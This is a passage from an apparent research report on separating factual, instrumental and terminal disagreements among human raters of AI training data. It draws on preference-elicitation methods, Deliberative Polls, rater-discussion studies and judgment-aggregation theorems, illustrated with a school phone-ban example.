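A list of principles also doesn't specify how to resolve conflicts between them. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model that read the whole list with a simple majority vote among the principles. The two picked the same response only 73% of the time. Different language models also agreed on which response a given principle favoured only 73% of the time, while a single model agreed with itself 81% of the time. Filtering out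 weak principles and rewriting vague ones raised agreement between the model and the majority vote to 78%. Even then, the model predicted only about 66% of people's choices on new pairs, where guessing would get 50%.

This is a serious limitation for finding disagreements about ends. Raters 3 and 4 could both endorse "support learning" and "respect pupils' freedom", but they disagree about how much each matters, and the list doesn't record that.

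*Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues, 2026) stages a debate between personas about each comparison to collect a wider range of possible reasons, then derives principles from the debate. On two benchmarks of creative tasks, this method predicted preferences more accurately on average than earlier principle-based methods. The debate produces reasons someone might have had for a choice, but not evidence that a particular rater had them.

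### Questions that begin with "if"

A conditional question asks what a rater would choose if a disputed claim were true. The rater sees the same two responses with an assumption added, and the developer records the new choice beside the original one. The table shows how the phone panel would answer in the version where rater 3 values the lost freedom at 10.3.

| Assumption | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 |
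|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | B | B | B | A |
| Phones certainly harm learning | A | B | B | A |
| A ban would certainly cut phone use | B | A | B | A |
| Both | A | A | B | A |

Rater 1 switches when the assumption is about phones and learning, so the disagreement with rater 4 is factual. Rater 2 switches when it is about what a ban would do, so that disagreement is instrumental. Rater 3 never switches, which suggests a terminal disagreement. The last question is needed because a rater may doubt both claims. If a rater gave each claim a probability of 0.2, either assumption alone would raise the expected gain in learning from 0.4 to 2, still less than the 4 they lose in freedom.

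The question's wording matters. In the original panel, rater 3 valued the lost freedom at 9. If the question said both claims were certainly true, a ban would bring 10 in regained learning, and rater 3 would switch to A. A developer would then conclude that raters 3 and 4 had different beliefs, when their beliefs were identical. The mistake comes from the word "certainly", which makes rater 3 more confident than rater 4 is. If the question gave each claim a nine in ten chance, rater 3 would still choose B.

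One answer may not be enough either. When both claims are certain, rater 3 opposes the ban so narrowly that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts they would choose A about 43% of the time.

Asking raters to assume one thing can also change their other beliefs in ways the developer didn't intend. A ban that is certain to cut phone use sounds strict, with searches and confiscations, so rater 2 may expect it to restrict pupils' freedom more. People may also answer without accepting the assumption, as the students' reactions to Julie and Mark showed. The developer could specify the type of ban and then ask whether the rater found the assumption believable, but conditional questions can only test beliefs that someone thought to ask about.

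### Probabilities alongside choices

A developer can also ask raters how likely they think a claim is, instead of asking them to assume it. Rater 1 would put the chance that phones harm learning at 20%, while the others would put it at 90%. Rater 2 would similarly differ from the others on whether a ban would cut phone use. Raters 3 and 4 would give the same probabilities but choose differently, which would suggest that they disagree about ends.

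These answers show that raters 1 and 4 have different beliefs, but not that the difference explains their choices. For example, if rater 1 valued the lost freedom at 9 rather than 4, sharing rater 4's beliefs would not change rater 1's choice. A conditional question could reveal this, so the two methods work better together.

HelpSteer2's raters answered a simpler question of this type. They could say whether they were very confident, somewhat confident or unsure about their correctness score, and the guidelines told them to choose "unsure" if they couldn't verify key information. These answers could help a developer separate firm beliefs from guesses, but each one covers a whole response, which may contain several disputed claims.

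Raters may also misreport their beliefs to give their side more influence, even if they have no wish to show allegiance. If rater 1 knows that the developer will use the stated probabilities to decide what the model says about phones, rater 1 can sway that decision more by answering 0% than by answering 20%.

Payments can make it costly for raters to misstate their beliefs. Suppose a rater states a probability r and loses (1 − r)² pounds if the claim turns out to be true, or r² pounds if it turns out to be false. A rater who believes the probability is 0.2 can expect to lose 16p by saying so and 20p by answering 0. Under this rule, an honest answer has the lowest expected loss, but a rater with strong views might give up 4p to influence a chatbot. Someone also has to find out whether the claim is true before the payment can be settled. That could be practical for claims about the effects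 of a phone ban, but no outcome could show whether a rater had misstated their values.

Quality checks can also give raters a reason to report what they expect others to say. The vendor that collected HelpSteer2's ratings, for example, discarded the work of raters who consistently disagreed with others. This probably removed some careless work, but raters who conform to avoid having their work discarded would hide the disagreements that a developer wants to study.

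### Interviews about values

A rater who never switches answers on conditional questions may still want something only as a means to an end. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes a process called moral graph elicitation, which is meant to identify ends directly. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, the paper defines values as criteria that people use in making choices and that are not merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might look for one that is open and has an intimate atmosphere. Only intimacy counts as a value, because it is part of what the person cares about in the friendship.

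Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old was always at the computer instead of doing homework, and a user who wanted to know what weapons the January 6 rioters had used. GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what a chatbot should consider in its reply. If the participant answered with a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 could ask what good thing the rule was meant to protect. It could also ask about a time when the participant had lived by the value, or about someone they admired for it and what that person would pay attention to.

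GPT-4 also checked whether the participant cared about these things for their own sake. It then wrote a "values card" that the participant could edit, with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. An interview like this might show whether rater 3 values pupils' freedom for its own sake or for the self-control it teaches.

Participants next judged which values were wiser. The paper defines one value as wiser than another in a given context if people who learn to choose by it no longer need the other. It may clarify what was important about the other value, or balance that value against further concerns. GPT-4 wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person had become wiser, or answered "not sure". When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values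 for that context. These arrows connect the values into a network called the moral graph. The researchers then ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm that gives a value a higher score if people judge it wiser than other high-scoring values.

The researchers ran the process with 500 Americans, representative of the country in age, sex and political affiliation. About 97% ended up with a values card. The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, which formed only one small loop. Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value ended up in a fair position. On the abortion question, the most common value among people who had considered or had an abortion was "Informed Autonomy". It rose in the PageRank ranking as more participants voted, although nobody had designated people with that experience as experts.

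The results show that participants liked the process, but they are weaker evidence that the cards contain only ends. One criterion is whether the chatbot can help the girl find people with more wisdom and life experience to give her perspective. Someone might drop this criterion if they learned that such people usually give bad advice. Participants also agreed that helping users articulate their own understanding was wiser than giving them a list of viewpoints, but this agreement could be a shared belief about what works.

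The process may also make people seem to agree more than they do. GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change of values look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway participants. Stories about the opposite change would be a useful check, since people might call that wiser too. The researchers also left conflicts out of the graph when they were unresolved, which was about 4% of the time.

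Participants approved of values from their own question about as often (38.2%) as values from the other two questions (38.3%). Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values apply to new situations, but the rates would also match if people found the cards agreeable regardless of the question.

The 2024 paper did not train a model on the graph. Bell and colleagues later trained two models, each on a constitution of ten principles. They derived one constitution from HelpSteer2's choices alone, using inverse constitutional AI. For the other, they took five principles from HelpSteer2's written reasons and five from PRISM's statements of values. When given 100 prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, the model trained on the choices-only constitution made harmful or violent suggestions in 37% of its replies, compared with 11% for the other model.

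41 of 51 participants also preferred the second constitution for personal use. The statements of values probably explain much of this preference, because every answer that mentioned valuing safety, ethics or fairness favoured this constitution, and those themes are much more common in PRISM than in HelpSteer2's reasons. This approach is cheaper than interviewing people because it uses existing text. But nobody asked the PRISM participants which of their wishes were means to something else, so the approach lacks the part of moral graph elicitation most relevant to ends.

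### Time and attention

The median participant in the moral graph study needed 15 minutes for the interview, which comes to roughly 125 hours for 500 people and three questions. A developer could interview each rater once and reuse the results across prompts, if the rater's values stay the same from one prompt to the next. Conditional and probability questions concern particular claims, so raters have to answer new ones for each topic.

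The dataset in *HelpSteer3-Preference* has 40,476 pairs with at least three raters each. If an extra question took 20 seconds, asking three raters about every pair would take about 675 hours. It would make more sense to ask only about pairs on which raters disagreed about something that could involve facts, means or ends. By the earlier count, these make up about 10% to 15% of MultiPref. If the share is similar here, each question would take about 70 to 100 hours.

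Extra questions also add to raters' mental effort. To reduce that effort, Wang and colleagues showed raters two responses per prompt, rather than the four in an earlier dataset. The order of the questions may matter too. Asking about beliefs first could make raters give them more weight when they choose, while asking afterwards lets raters adjust their stated beliefs to fit the choice. A developer could randomise the order for a small group of raters and measure how much the answers change before paying for the full set.

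## Which disagreements remain after people learn and deliberate?

A developer could give all raters the same information and time to discuss it, then ask them to choose again. The aim is to change what raters believe, whereas a conditional question only has them imagine holding a different belief. If two raters who disagreed before now agree, their disagreement was probably about facts or means. If they still disagree, it may be about ends.

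If a briefing and a discussion gave everyone on the phone panel rater 4's beliefs, raters 1 and 2 would switch to response A. Only rater 3, who has different ends, would still disagree.

In real discussions, people may give in to a majority or hold on to a mistaken belief, so the disagreement that remains may not be terminal. Political scientists have the most experience with this kind of test, having run a version of it on samples of the public since 1994.

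### How a Deliberative Poll works

An ordinary poll records what people think now, even if they have barely considered the question. A Deliberative Poll aims to find out what the public would think if it knew more and had thought harder. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers interview a random sample of the public and invite them to a weekend event.
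2. Everyone who accepts receives a balanced briefing with the main arguments for and against each policy.
3. At the event, the researchers randomly assign participants to small groups. Trained moderators keep the discussion civil and make sure that each group considers all the arguments in the briefing.
4. Each group agrees on questions to put to a panel of experts or policymakers with competing views.
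5. Participants answer the original survey again.

The final survey asks each person for their own view. Nobody asks the groups to reach a decision or a consensus.

### Clearer disagreement, but not less of it

If most political disagreement came from ignorance, opinions should converge over a weekend of learning and deliberation. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) examined whether people came to see the options in the same way, which is a subtler change than convergence. They used nine Deliberative Polls covering 13 issues: six polls on electricity in Texas, two on the monarchy in Britain and Australia, and one on an airport and property tax sharing around New Haven, Connecticut.

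Their measure depends on the idea of single-peaked preferences. Suppose a school is considering an all-day phone ban, a ban during lessons only, or no ban. These options form a line from strictest to most lenient. A person's ranking is single-peaked on that line if each step away from their favourite, in either direction, leads to an option they like less.

| Best | Middle | Worst | Single-peaked? |
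|---|---|---|---|
| All-day ban | Lessons only | No ban | yes |
| Lessons only | No ban | All-day ban | yes |
| No ban | All-day ban | Lessons only | no |

The person in the last row likes the compromise least, perhaps because they expect a lessons-only ban to cause daily arguments and achieve nothing. If equal numbers of people hold these three rankings, two thirds prefer an all-day ban to a lessons-only ban, two thirds prefer a lessons-only ban to no ban, and two thirds prefer no ban to an all-day ban. Every option loses to another, so majority voting produces no winner. This can't happen if everyone's ranking is single-peaked on the same line, because the favourite of the person in the middle beats every other option.

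Large groups almost never meet this condition completely, so List and colleagues measured the largest share of people whose rankings fit a single line. In the example, that share is two thirds. Across the 13 issues, the share rose by an average of 10 percentage points between the first survey and the last. It rose by 14 points on issues that had received little public attention, such as electricity policy, and hardly changed on the three most prominent issues. Where the surveys included enough factual questions, List and colleagues also compared participants who knew more at the end with those who knew less. The share rose by 15 points among the half who knew more and by 5 points among the half who knew less.

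Participants came to "agree about what they are disagreeing about", in the paper's words, but they did not converge on the same favourite. An index of agreement on first choices rose on only four of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average.

In the paper's energy example, people may learn that coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but costs more, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive. Once they agree on this order, any remaining disagreement may be mainly about how much they would pay for cleaner power. We would expect this if learning removed disagreements about facts and means but left those about ends.

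But a rise in single-peaked rankings doesn't prove that this happened. Two people who place the fuels in the same order may want different ones because they disagree about how much harm pollution does, which is a question of fact. People may also copy a ranking typical of politicians they support. List and colleagues doubt that copying explains the whole effect, because the change was greatest among participants who seemed to have learned the most. Still, people who pick up facts easily may also quickly notice which opinions go together.

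### Does the briefing or the discussion change minds?

A briefing is much cheaper than a weekend of discussion, so a developer would want to know whether a briefing alone is enough. The New Haven poll included an experiment on this. All 132 participants received the briefing on both issues, but 64, chosen at random, discussed the airport first and the other 68 discussed tax sharing first. They answered the survey before the event, after the first session and at the end.

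Discussion seems to explain most of the change in attitudes toward tax sharing. Farrar and colleagues scored attitudes from −1 to 1, with higher scores for people who preferred voluntary or state-encouraged sharing to leaving each town in full control. After the first session, the average had risen by 0.313 in the group that had discussed tax sharing and fallen by 0.012 in the group that had not. The second group's average rose by 0.318 when it discussed tax sharing later. Knowledge also rose more in the group that discussed tax sharing first. Its correct answers on the topic went from 24% to 64% during the first period, compared with 27% to 34% in the other group.

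The airport results were different. Both groups became less keen on expansion before or during the first session, by 0.168 in the group that discussed it and 0.085 in the other, but the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Farrar and colleagues think this is because people already knew the issue. In the previous year, the main local newspaper had run 74 articles on airport expansion but mentioned tax sharing only seven times.

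The experiment can't separate the effects of the small groups from those of the expert panels, because each session included both. It also doesn't show how carefully people read the briefing at home. Raters who had to read a fact sheet just before choosing might take in more of it. Even so, the tax-sharing result suggests that a developer shouldn't assume people will learn the information they are given.

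People who attend may also differ from those who don't. Only 133 of the 1,032 people interviewed came to the event. About a third of participants had been to graduate school, compared with an eighth of the local voting population.

### Estimating informed opinions from a survey

Researchers can also estimate, without teaching people anything, what they would think if they knew more. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues call the views people would hold with unlimited information and reflection "full-consideration attitudes". They compare these with the informed opinions that several political scientists, including Scott Althaus, have simulated from survey data.

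In a typical simulation, a researcher surveys people's opinions, knowledge and backgrounds. A statistical model then estimates how opinion varies with knowledge among people with similar backgrounds, and predicts what everyone would think if they had the highest level of knowledge.

In an invented example, half of a group of raters are parents. Among raters who know little about research on phones, 40% of both parents and non-parents support a ban. Among those who know a lot, 70% of parents and 50% of non-parents support it. The simulation would estimate informed support at 60% and predict a gap of 20 percentage points between parents and non-parents. That gap might reflect a difference in ends that ignorance had hidden.

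To use this method, a developer would only need to add a short quiz and some questions about raters' backgrounds. But knowledgeable people may differ from others in ways the survey doesn't record. Some parents may have read the research because they were already worried about phones, so reading it might not lead other parents to the same view. A Deliberative Poll avoids this problem by comparing the same people before and after they learn.

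### Agreeing on what a dispute is about

People who still want different things may agree on what is at stake. In *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006) call this meta-consensus and describe three forms of it. The last column of the table matches these forms to the kinds of disagreement in this report.

| Form | What people agree on | Disagreement that may remain |
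|---|---|---|
| Normative | The other side's values are legitimate | terminal |
| Epistemic | The other side's beliefs are credible and relevant | factual or instrumental |
| Preference | Which options are acceptable, or how to arrange them, for example on one line | any of the three |

Dryzek and Niemeyer's categories don't exactly match facts, means and ends. They divide the reasons for a preference into values and beliefs. The beliefs are mainly about how an action would affect the things people value, so their scheme has no separate category for facts that don't depend on what anyone decides.

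Their main example is the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through a rainforest in north-eastern Australia. Two groups put the environment first but disagreed about means. The first wanted to close the road because they thought it did damage, while the second wanted to keep it because they thought tourists would come to care about the forest. A third group wanted to keep the road for the sake of an isolated community, so they agreed with the second group on what to do but not on what mattered most.

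*The Ends of Deliberation* (Niemeyer and Dryzek, 2007) describes a citizens' jury of 12 people who spent four days considering a road. Before and after, the jurors sorted 42 statements on a scale from −4 (strongest disagreement) to 4 (strongest agreement). Several beliefs changed substantially. The average score for the claim that erosion from the road was permanently damaging coral reefs fell from 1.4 to −0.8. The score for the claim that the road was important for quick access fell from 0.5 to −0.67, as the jurors took account of an existing inland route.

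The jurors' basic values changed much less. They cared about both the community and the environment throughout, but at first many thought that helping one meant harming the other. At the start, no option was the first choice of more than four of the 12 jurors. By the end, seven wanted to close the road. The apparent conflict of values was therefore partly a disagreement about means, since the community had another way to travel. The five jurors who still wanted to keep the road open may have differed from the others in their ends. We can't tell from one jury how often disputes turn out this way.

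Dryzek and Niemeyer also describe a dispute between gay activists and fundamentalist Christians in a group of 60 to 70 people that met for months to advise Colorado's government on preventing HIV. Both sides kept their values, but they agreed that prevention should suit communities with different moral views. Their plan included both moral education in schools and sexually explicit material for gay people, although each side still objected to one of these. This seems a strong case of terminal disagreement, but one Christian participant made a claim that was partly about what works, arguing that people would keep putting themselves in danger unless they saw HIV as a moral issue.

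Niemeyer and his colleagues later developed the Deliberative Reason Index, which measures how closely people's preferences follow from their reasons. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2024) uses participants' ratings of about 20 to 40 statements on an issue and their rankings of the options. For every pair of participants, the index compares how far the two agree on the statements with how far they agree on the options. It is high when pairs agree about as much on the options as on the statements. The index rose in the vast majority of 19 forums, and the rise depended most on whether organisers had first helped participants to work as a group.

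A high score suggests that people's stated reasons account for the remaining disagreement. It doesn't show whether those reasons are beliefs or values, because the statements include both. A developer could adapt the method to score the two separately. If pairs of raters held similar beliefs after a discussion and their choices differed only when their values did, this would be good evidence of terminal disagreement. The split would be rough because, according to Niemeyer and Dryzek, real deliberation has no neat division between beliefs and desires.

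### When raters discuss their labels

Discussion can also settle some disputes between people who label data. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018), 316 online raters worked on two tasks. In one, they used a written definition to decide whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a particular place. In the other, they decided whether an Amazon review was sarcastic, without being given a definition.

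Raters first labelled the items alone. The researchers then formed groups of three with one dissenter on each case, although some groups lost a member, leaving one rater on each side. Group members explained their labels in a written chat and could highlight parts of the text as evidence. After two rounds, each member privately chose a label again or marked the case "irresolvable". A case counted as resolved only if everyone chose the same label.

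The rate of stalemates did not differ significantly between the more subjective task and the less subjective one. The perceived cause of the disagreement mattered more. Groups were less likely to agree if more of their members blamed subjectivity, a vague definition or contradictory evidence. In the statistical model, the odds of agreement when everyone blamed subjectivity were about a ninth of the odds when nobody did. However, raters gave these explanations after the discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because they had failed to agree on it.

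Discussion also made labels more accurate on the sentences with a known answer. Raters who only reconsidered their labels did not clearly improve, and neither did those who saw that others disagreed but couldn't discuss the labels with them. Exchanging reasons therefore seems to have helped, although these two comparison groups had only 24 and 26 members.

None of these disputes was about ends. Two people who disagree about whether a review is sarcastic differ over what the writer meant or what counts as sarcasm. Some of the disputes still remained after discussion, so a developer can't conclude that people have different values just because they still disagree.

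Discussion is also the wrong remedy if raters lack information. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) try to pick the right remedy for each item by asking raters for a range instead of a single score. Suppose two raters judge how toxic a comment is on a scale from 0 to 1. If both answer "0.2 to 0.8", the wide ranges suggest that the comment is ambiguous. If one answers "0.1 to 0.2" and the other "0.8 to 0.9", both are confident but they disagree.

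For ambiguous items, Chen and Zhang added context, such as the comment the writer was replying to. For disputed items, they had small groups discuss the disagreement and write a guideline, then gave the guidelines to new raters. They tested both remedies on 50 online comments and on 50 pairs of words that raters scored for similarity.

| Items | Remedy | Word pairs | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most ambiguous 10% | context | ambiguity fell 21.4% | ambiguity fell 25.7% |
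| Most disputed 10% | guidelines from discussion | disagreement fell 22.2% | disagreement fell 11.2% |

Each of these groups contained only about five items. Extreme scores also tend to become less extreme when measured again, but this probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because adding context did not significantly reduce disagreement on the disputed items. Chen and Zhang then simulated giving each item the remedy indicated by its scores. Average ambiguity and disagreement across all items fell, but not significantly.

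When Chen and Zhang added context to every item, average disagreement rose by 2.1% for word pairs and 3.5% for comments, but neither increase was significant. If the increases are real, some raters had appeared to agree only because they were unsure what an item meant, and the added context revealed their disagreement.

The guidelines may have reduced disagreement without changing anyone's mind. One guideline was "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic." New raters who follow this rule will give similar scores even if they have different views about harsh attacks on a policy. A rule like this could hide a disagreement about ends as easily as it clears up confusion about the task.

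### When people agree for the wrong reasons

Members of a discussion group may also conform to avoid conflict or defer to someone of higher status. Their agreement would then hide their disagreements. Luskin and colleagues looked for signs of this in data from 21 Deliberative Polls, covering 5,736 participants in 372 small groups and 2,601 cases of a group discussing an issue.

They reasoned that social pressure should tend to bring a group's opinions closer together, push its average towards the nearer extreme, and pull the average towards the initial view of members who were male, richer or better educated. Opinions moved closer together in 59.5% of cases. The average moved towards the nearer extreme in 45.4% of cases, and towards the view of advantaged members in 45% to 49%, depending on the type of advantage.

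The average effects were also small. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of opinion within a group shrank by only 0.013, even though the typical participant's attitude moved by about 0.2.

These results are reassuring about Deliberative Polls, but they don't rule out conformity in particular groups. The study also didn't test for deference to members who were merely confident or talkative. We would expect figures close to 50% if people weighed the arguments fairly, but also if their opinions changed at random.

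Luskin and colleagues think Deliberative Polls produce less conformity because they mix people at random, don't ask for a group decision and discourage shows of hands. They expect more conformity in groups that have to reach a consensus or vote in public.

The 2018 study of raters reduced the pressure to agree in some ways and added to it in another. Raters made their final choices privately and could call a case irresolvable, but the researchers also rewarded unanimity by offering them 50 cents for each case in which the whole group gave the correct answer. When two raters faced one dissenter, everyone adopted the majority's label in about half of the cases, which the researchers took as a sign that groupthink was not a problem. But the other half includes cases that stayed unresolved, so the result doesn't show that dissenters won as often as majorities did.

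Groups were also less likely to agree when their members wrote similar amounts, so some agreement may have come from one person writing most of the discussion. That person may often have been right, because among resolved cases with a known answer, groups that participated more equally also made more errors. Schaekermann and colleagues found this surprising, since people usually consider balanced participation a strength.

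To find the remaining disagreements, a developer should follow the Deliberative Poll more closely by letting raters make their final choices privately and not rewarding agreement. The developer could also ask raters again some weeks later, because someone who had only given in to the group might return to their earlier view.

### When mistaken beliefs survive

The opposite error is to treat a persistent factual disagreement as a difference in ends. By the end of the New Haven weekend, participants answered 59% of the factual questions correctly, up from 37%. The test for terminal disagreement requires people to share the relevant facts, and the participants who still disagreed may not have shared them.

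A rater's beliefs can also change without changing their choice. Suppose a discussion raises rater 1's probability that phones harm learning from 0.2 to 0.4. The expected gain from a ban becomes 0.4 × 0.9 × 10 = 3.6, still less than the value of 4 that rater 1 places on the lost freedom. Rater 1 still chooses B, as rater 3 does, and a developer who looked only at their choices would conclude that both had different ends from rater 4. Had the probability risen to 0.5, the gain would have been 4.5 and rater 1 would have switched.

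This mistake is most likely on familiar topics. Farrar and colleagues suggest that people may barely change their views on such a topic either because they are already well informed or because they hold firm views based on poor information. The survey results would look the same in both cases. Some people hold beliefs about capital punishment partly because those beliefs fit their moral views, and beliefs of this kind may be particularly hard to change.

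After the discussion, a developer can reduce this risk by asking raters again how likely the disputed claims are to be true. If their answers remain far apart, the discussion hasn't yet shown whether they disagree about ends.

### Briefings from an AI

Discussion takes a lot of time. In the 2018 study, each rater spent about an hour on ten short texts. At that rate, it would take a combined 400 to 600 hours of rater time for four raters to discuss each of the 1,000 to 1,500 MultiPref pairs that might involve facts, means or ends. Chatbot responses are also usually longer than the study's texts. A developer might save time by having an AI brief each rater and answer their questions.

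The AI might persuade raters instead of informing them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues report four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. AI systems were reliably more persuasive than human experts, including world championship debaters, even when the experts chose their issues, did research beforehand and could win £1,000. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children.

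AI's advantage over humans in persuasion seems to come from supplying more information more quickly. Expert humans who had received coaching could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. This makes persuasion hard to distinguish from learning, because both involve people changing their minds after receiving information. If an AI chose facts that favoured one side, raters might all come to agree with that side, and the developer could wrongly conclude that the raters' dispute had been factual.

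These experiments used systems to persuade people, so a briefing meant to be balanced should have less effect. But a model may favour one side even without instructions to do so. If raters' choices then became training data for the same model or its successor, the model's leanings could be mistaken for human preferences.

A developer could test whether raters' choices depend on which AI briefed them by randomly assigning raters to AIs that argue for opposite sides. If the two groups end up making similar choices, their agreement probably doesn't depend on who briefed them. If each group moves towards the side it heard, the developer has measured the AIs' persuasive power and still doesn't know what the raters would choose if they were well informed.

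## Why should beliefs and values be combined separately?

Some disagreement remains after any briefing, so a developer still has to combine several judgements into one training signal. In the phone question, most raters chose B, so a majority vote on their choices labels the pair B. The developer could instead count their answers on each premise.

| Claim | Raters who accept it | Raters who reject it |
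|---|---|---|
| Phones harm learning | 2, 3, 4 | 1 |
| A ban would cut phone use | 1, 3, 4 | 2 |
| Attainment matters more than pupils' freedom | 1, 2, 4 | 3 |
| Response A is better | 4 | 1, 2, 3 |

The panel accepts each of the three premises by three to one, and together they support A. So the developer gets B by counting the raters' choices and A by counting their reasons, even though all four raters reasoned correctly.

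### Counting verdicts or counting reasons

The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, studied this problem in courts where several judges decide a case. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, retell one of their examples. A defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. The first judge thinks the contract was valid but that the defendant didn't break it. The second thinks the defendant did what the contract forbade but that the contract wasn't valid. The third accepts both claims. A majority accepts each claim, yet two of the three judges find the defendant not liable.

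Lawyers call this the doctrinal paradox. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, Philip Pettit introduced the broader name "discursive dilemma" because any group that needs a common view on several connected questions can face it. List and Pettit describe three workers who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. There are three premises: that the danger is serious, that the device would work, and that the workers can bear the loss of pay. Each worker rejects a different one, so all three vote against the device even though a majority accepts each premise. Without rater 4, the phone panel has the same form, since the other three all choose B even though they accept every premise by two to one.

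Better voting rules cannot remove the problem entirely. List and Pettit proved the first of several impossibility theorems about it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises a later version about rules with four properties. Such a rule accepts any consistent set of opinions from each person, always produces a complete and consistent set of group opinions, decides each question only from people's answers to that question, and adopts any unanimous answer. If the questions are connected in the way the court's are, the only rule with all four properties is one that always copies the same person's opinions. Voting on premises avoids this by giving up the third property, because the group's verdict on the responses no longer depends on people's votes on them.

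One good reason to prefer the premises in the phone case is that the majority for B consists of three people with unrelated objections, each of which the rest of the panel rejects. But a vote on premises ignores how confident raters are and how much they care. The result would be the same whether rater 3 valued pupils' freedom slightly more than attainment or a hundred times more. Decision theory can keep that information by combining probabilities and values instead of votes.

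### A duel that both men want

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) shows what can go wrong if a group combines only choices. Two men must decide whether to fight a duel at dawn, in which one would win and the other would die. Either can back out.

| | Man 1 wins | No duel | Man 2 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for man 1 | 1 | 0 | −5 |
| Utility for man 2 | −5 | 0 | 1 |
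| Average | −2 | 0 | −2 |

Each man is at least 85% sure he would win. At 85%, he expects 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10 from fighting, which is better than 0, so both want the duel. If the men held similar beliefs, at least one would back out, because a man wants to fight only if he is more than 83% sure of winning.

The bottom row leads to a different answer. Averaged across the two men, the duel is worth −2 whoever wins, so it is worse than no duel whatever anyone believes about their skill. The men make the same choice because they want opposite outcomes and also hold opposite beliefs about who will win.

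The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) gives the example of a poor country that could build a bridge to a richer neighbour. One group of citizens hopes that foreign goods and customs will replace the old way of life, and expects the bridge to bring them in. Another group values the old way of life, and expects the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin argues that an international organisation should not treat this agreement as a reason to pay for it.

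Suppose one person thinks rain is more likely than not and prefers tea to coffee, while another thinks rain is less likely than not and prefers coffee. Both will prefer a plan that serves tea if it rains and coffee otherwise to the reverse plan. Mongin shows that, under the standard axioms for choice under uncertainty, two people who assign different probabilities to events and have opposite tastes about some pair of outcomes will agree spuriously on infinitely many choices.

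The same thing could happen in preference data. Suppose one rater wants pupils to use their phones less and expects a strict ban to work. Another wants pupils to keep their phones, and expects a strict ban to collapse within a month and discredit the idea of banning them. Both choose the response that recommends a strict ban, so the dataset records agreement. A developer who looks for hidden conflicts only where raters disagree would miss this one. About 61% of MultiPref pairs did not count as diverging, and nobody can tell from their labels how many of them were rated for opposite reasons.

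Unsure raters can also agree spuriously, even if they hold the same beliefs. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) gives an example in which two politicians, Ann and Bob, consider a reform. Both think the probability of a certain event is somewhere between 20% and 80%. If it happens, the reform gives Ann a gain of 30 and Bob a loss of 70. If it doesn't, Ann loses 70 and Bob gains 30. Neither will say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because Ann would expect to gain from the reform if the probability were 80%, and Bob would if it were 20%. But the average of their two payoffs is −20 whether or not the event happens.

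### Why respecting every agreement is impossible

The Pareto principle holds that if everyone in a group prefers one option to another, the group should too. It works well when people agree on all the probabilities. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that, in that case, a group that maximises expected utility and respects unanimous indifference must use a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

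Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser in 1979, and Mongin in 1995, proved that when members' beliefs differ, no acceptable rule can both follow the Pareto principle and make the group maximise expected utility as its members do. In the 1995 result, as Mongin explains it, a weak form of the principle forces the group to copy one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. With a strong form, there may be no rule at all.

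The duel shows how the conflict arises. Let w be the weight that the group puts on man 1's utility, and 1 − w the weight on man 2's. The group's utility is 6w − 5 if man 1 wins and 1 − 6w if man 2 wins. If w is between one sixth and five sixths, neither number is positive, so no belief about the winner could make the duel worth fighting. The group can endorse it only by giving one man more than five sixths of the weight. The theorems cover all possible choices at once, including cases of spurious unanimity far more extreme than this one.

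Gilboa and colleagues avoid the impossibility by weakening the principle. They call an option a lottery if everyone agrees on the probability of each of its outcomes. Their restricted Pareto condition applies only to lotteries: if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the group must be indifferent as well. They prove that a group which maximises expected utility meets this condition exactly when its beliefs and values have the following form:

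P₀(E) = Σ_i v_i · P_i(E)

u₀(x) = Σ_i w_i · u_i(x)

Here P_i(E) is the probability that person i gives to event E, u_i(x) is the value that person i puts on outcome x, and the subscript 0 stands for the group. The numbers v_i and w_i are weights, and the v_i add up to one. The group therefore combines its members' beliefs and values separately before working out which option is best.

A condition about agreed probabilities also settles how to combine disputed ones. The proof starts from an event E that everyone considers exactly 50% likely. One bet pays a good prize if E happens and a poor one if it doesn't, and a second bet does the reverse. Everyone is indifferent between the bets, so the group must be too, and it therefore also gives E a probability of 50%. Gilboa and colleagues then show that this is enough to make the group's probability for every other event a weighted sum of its members'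 probabilities.

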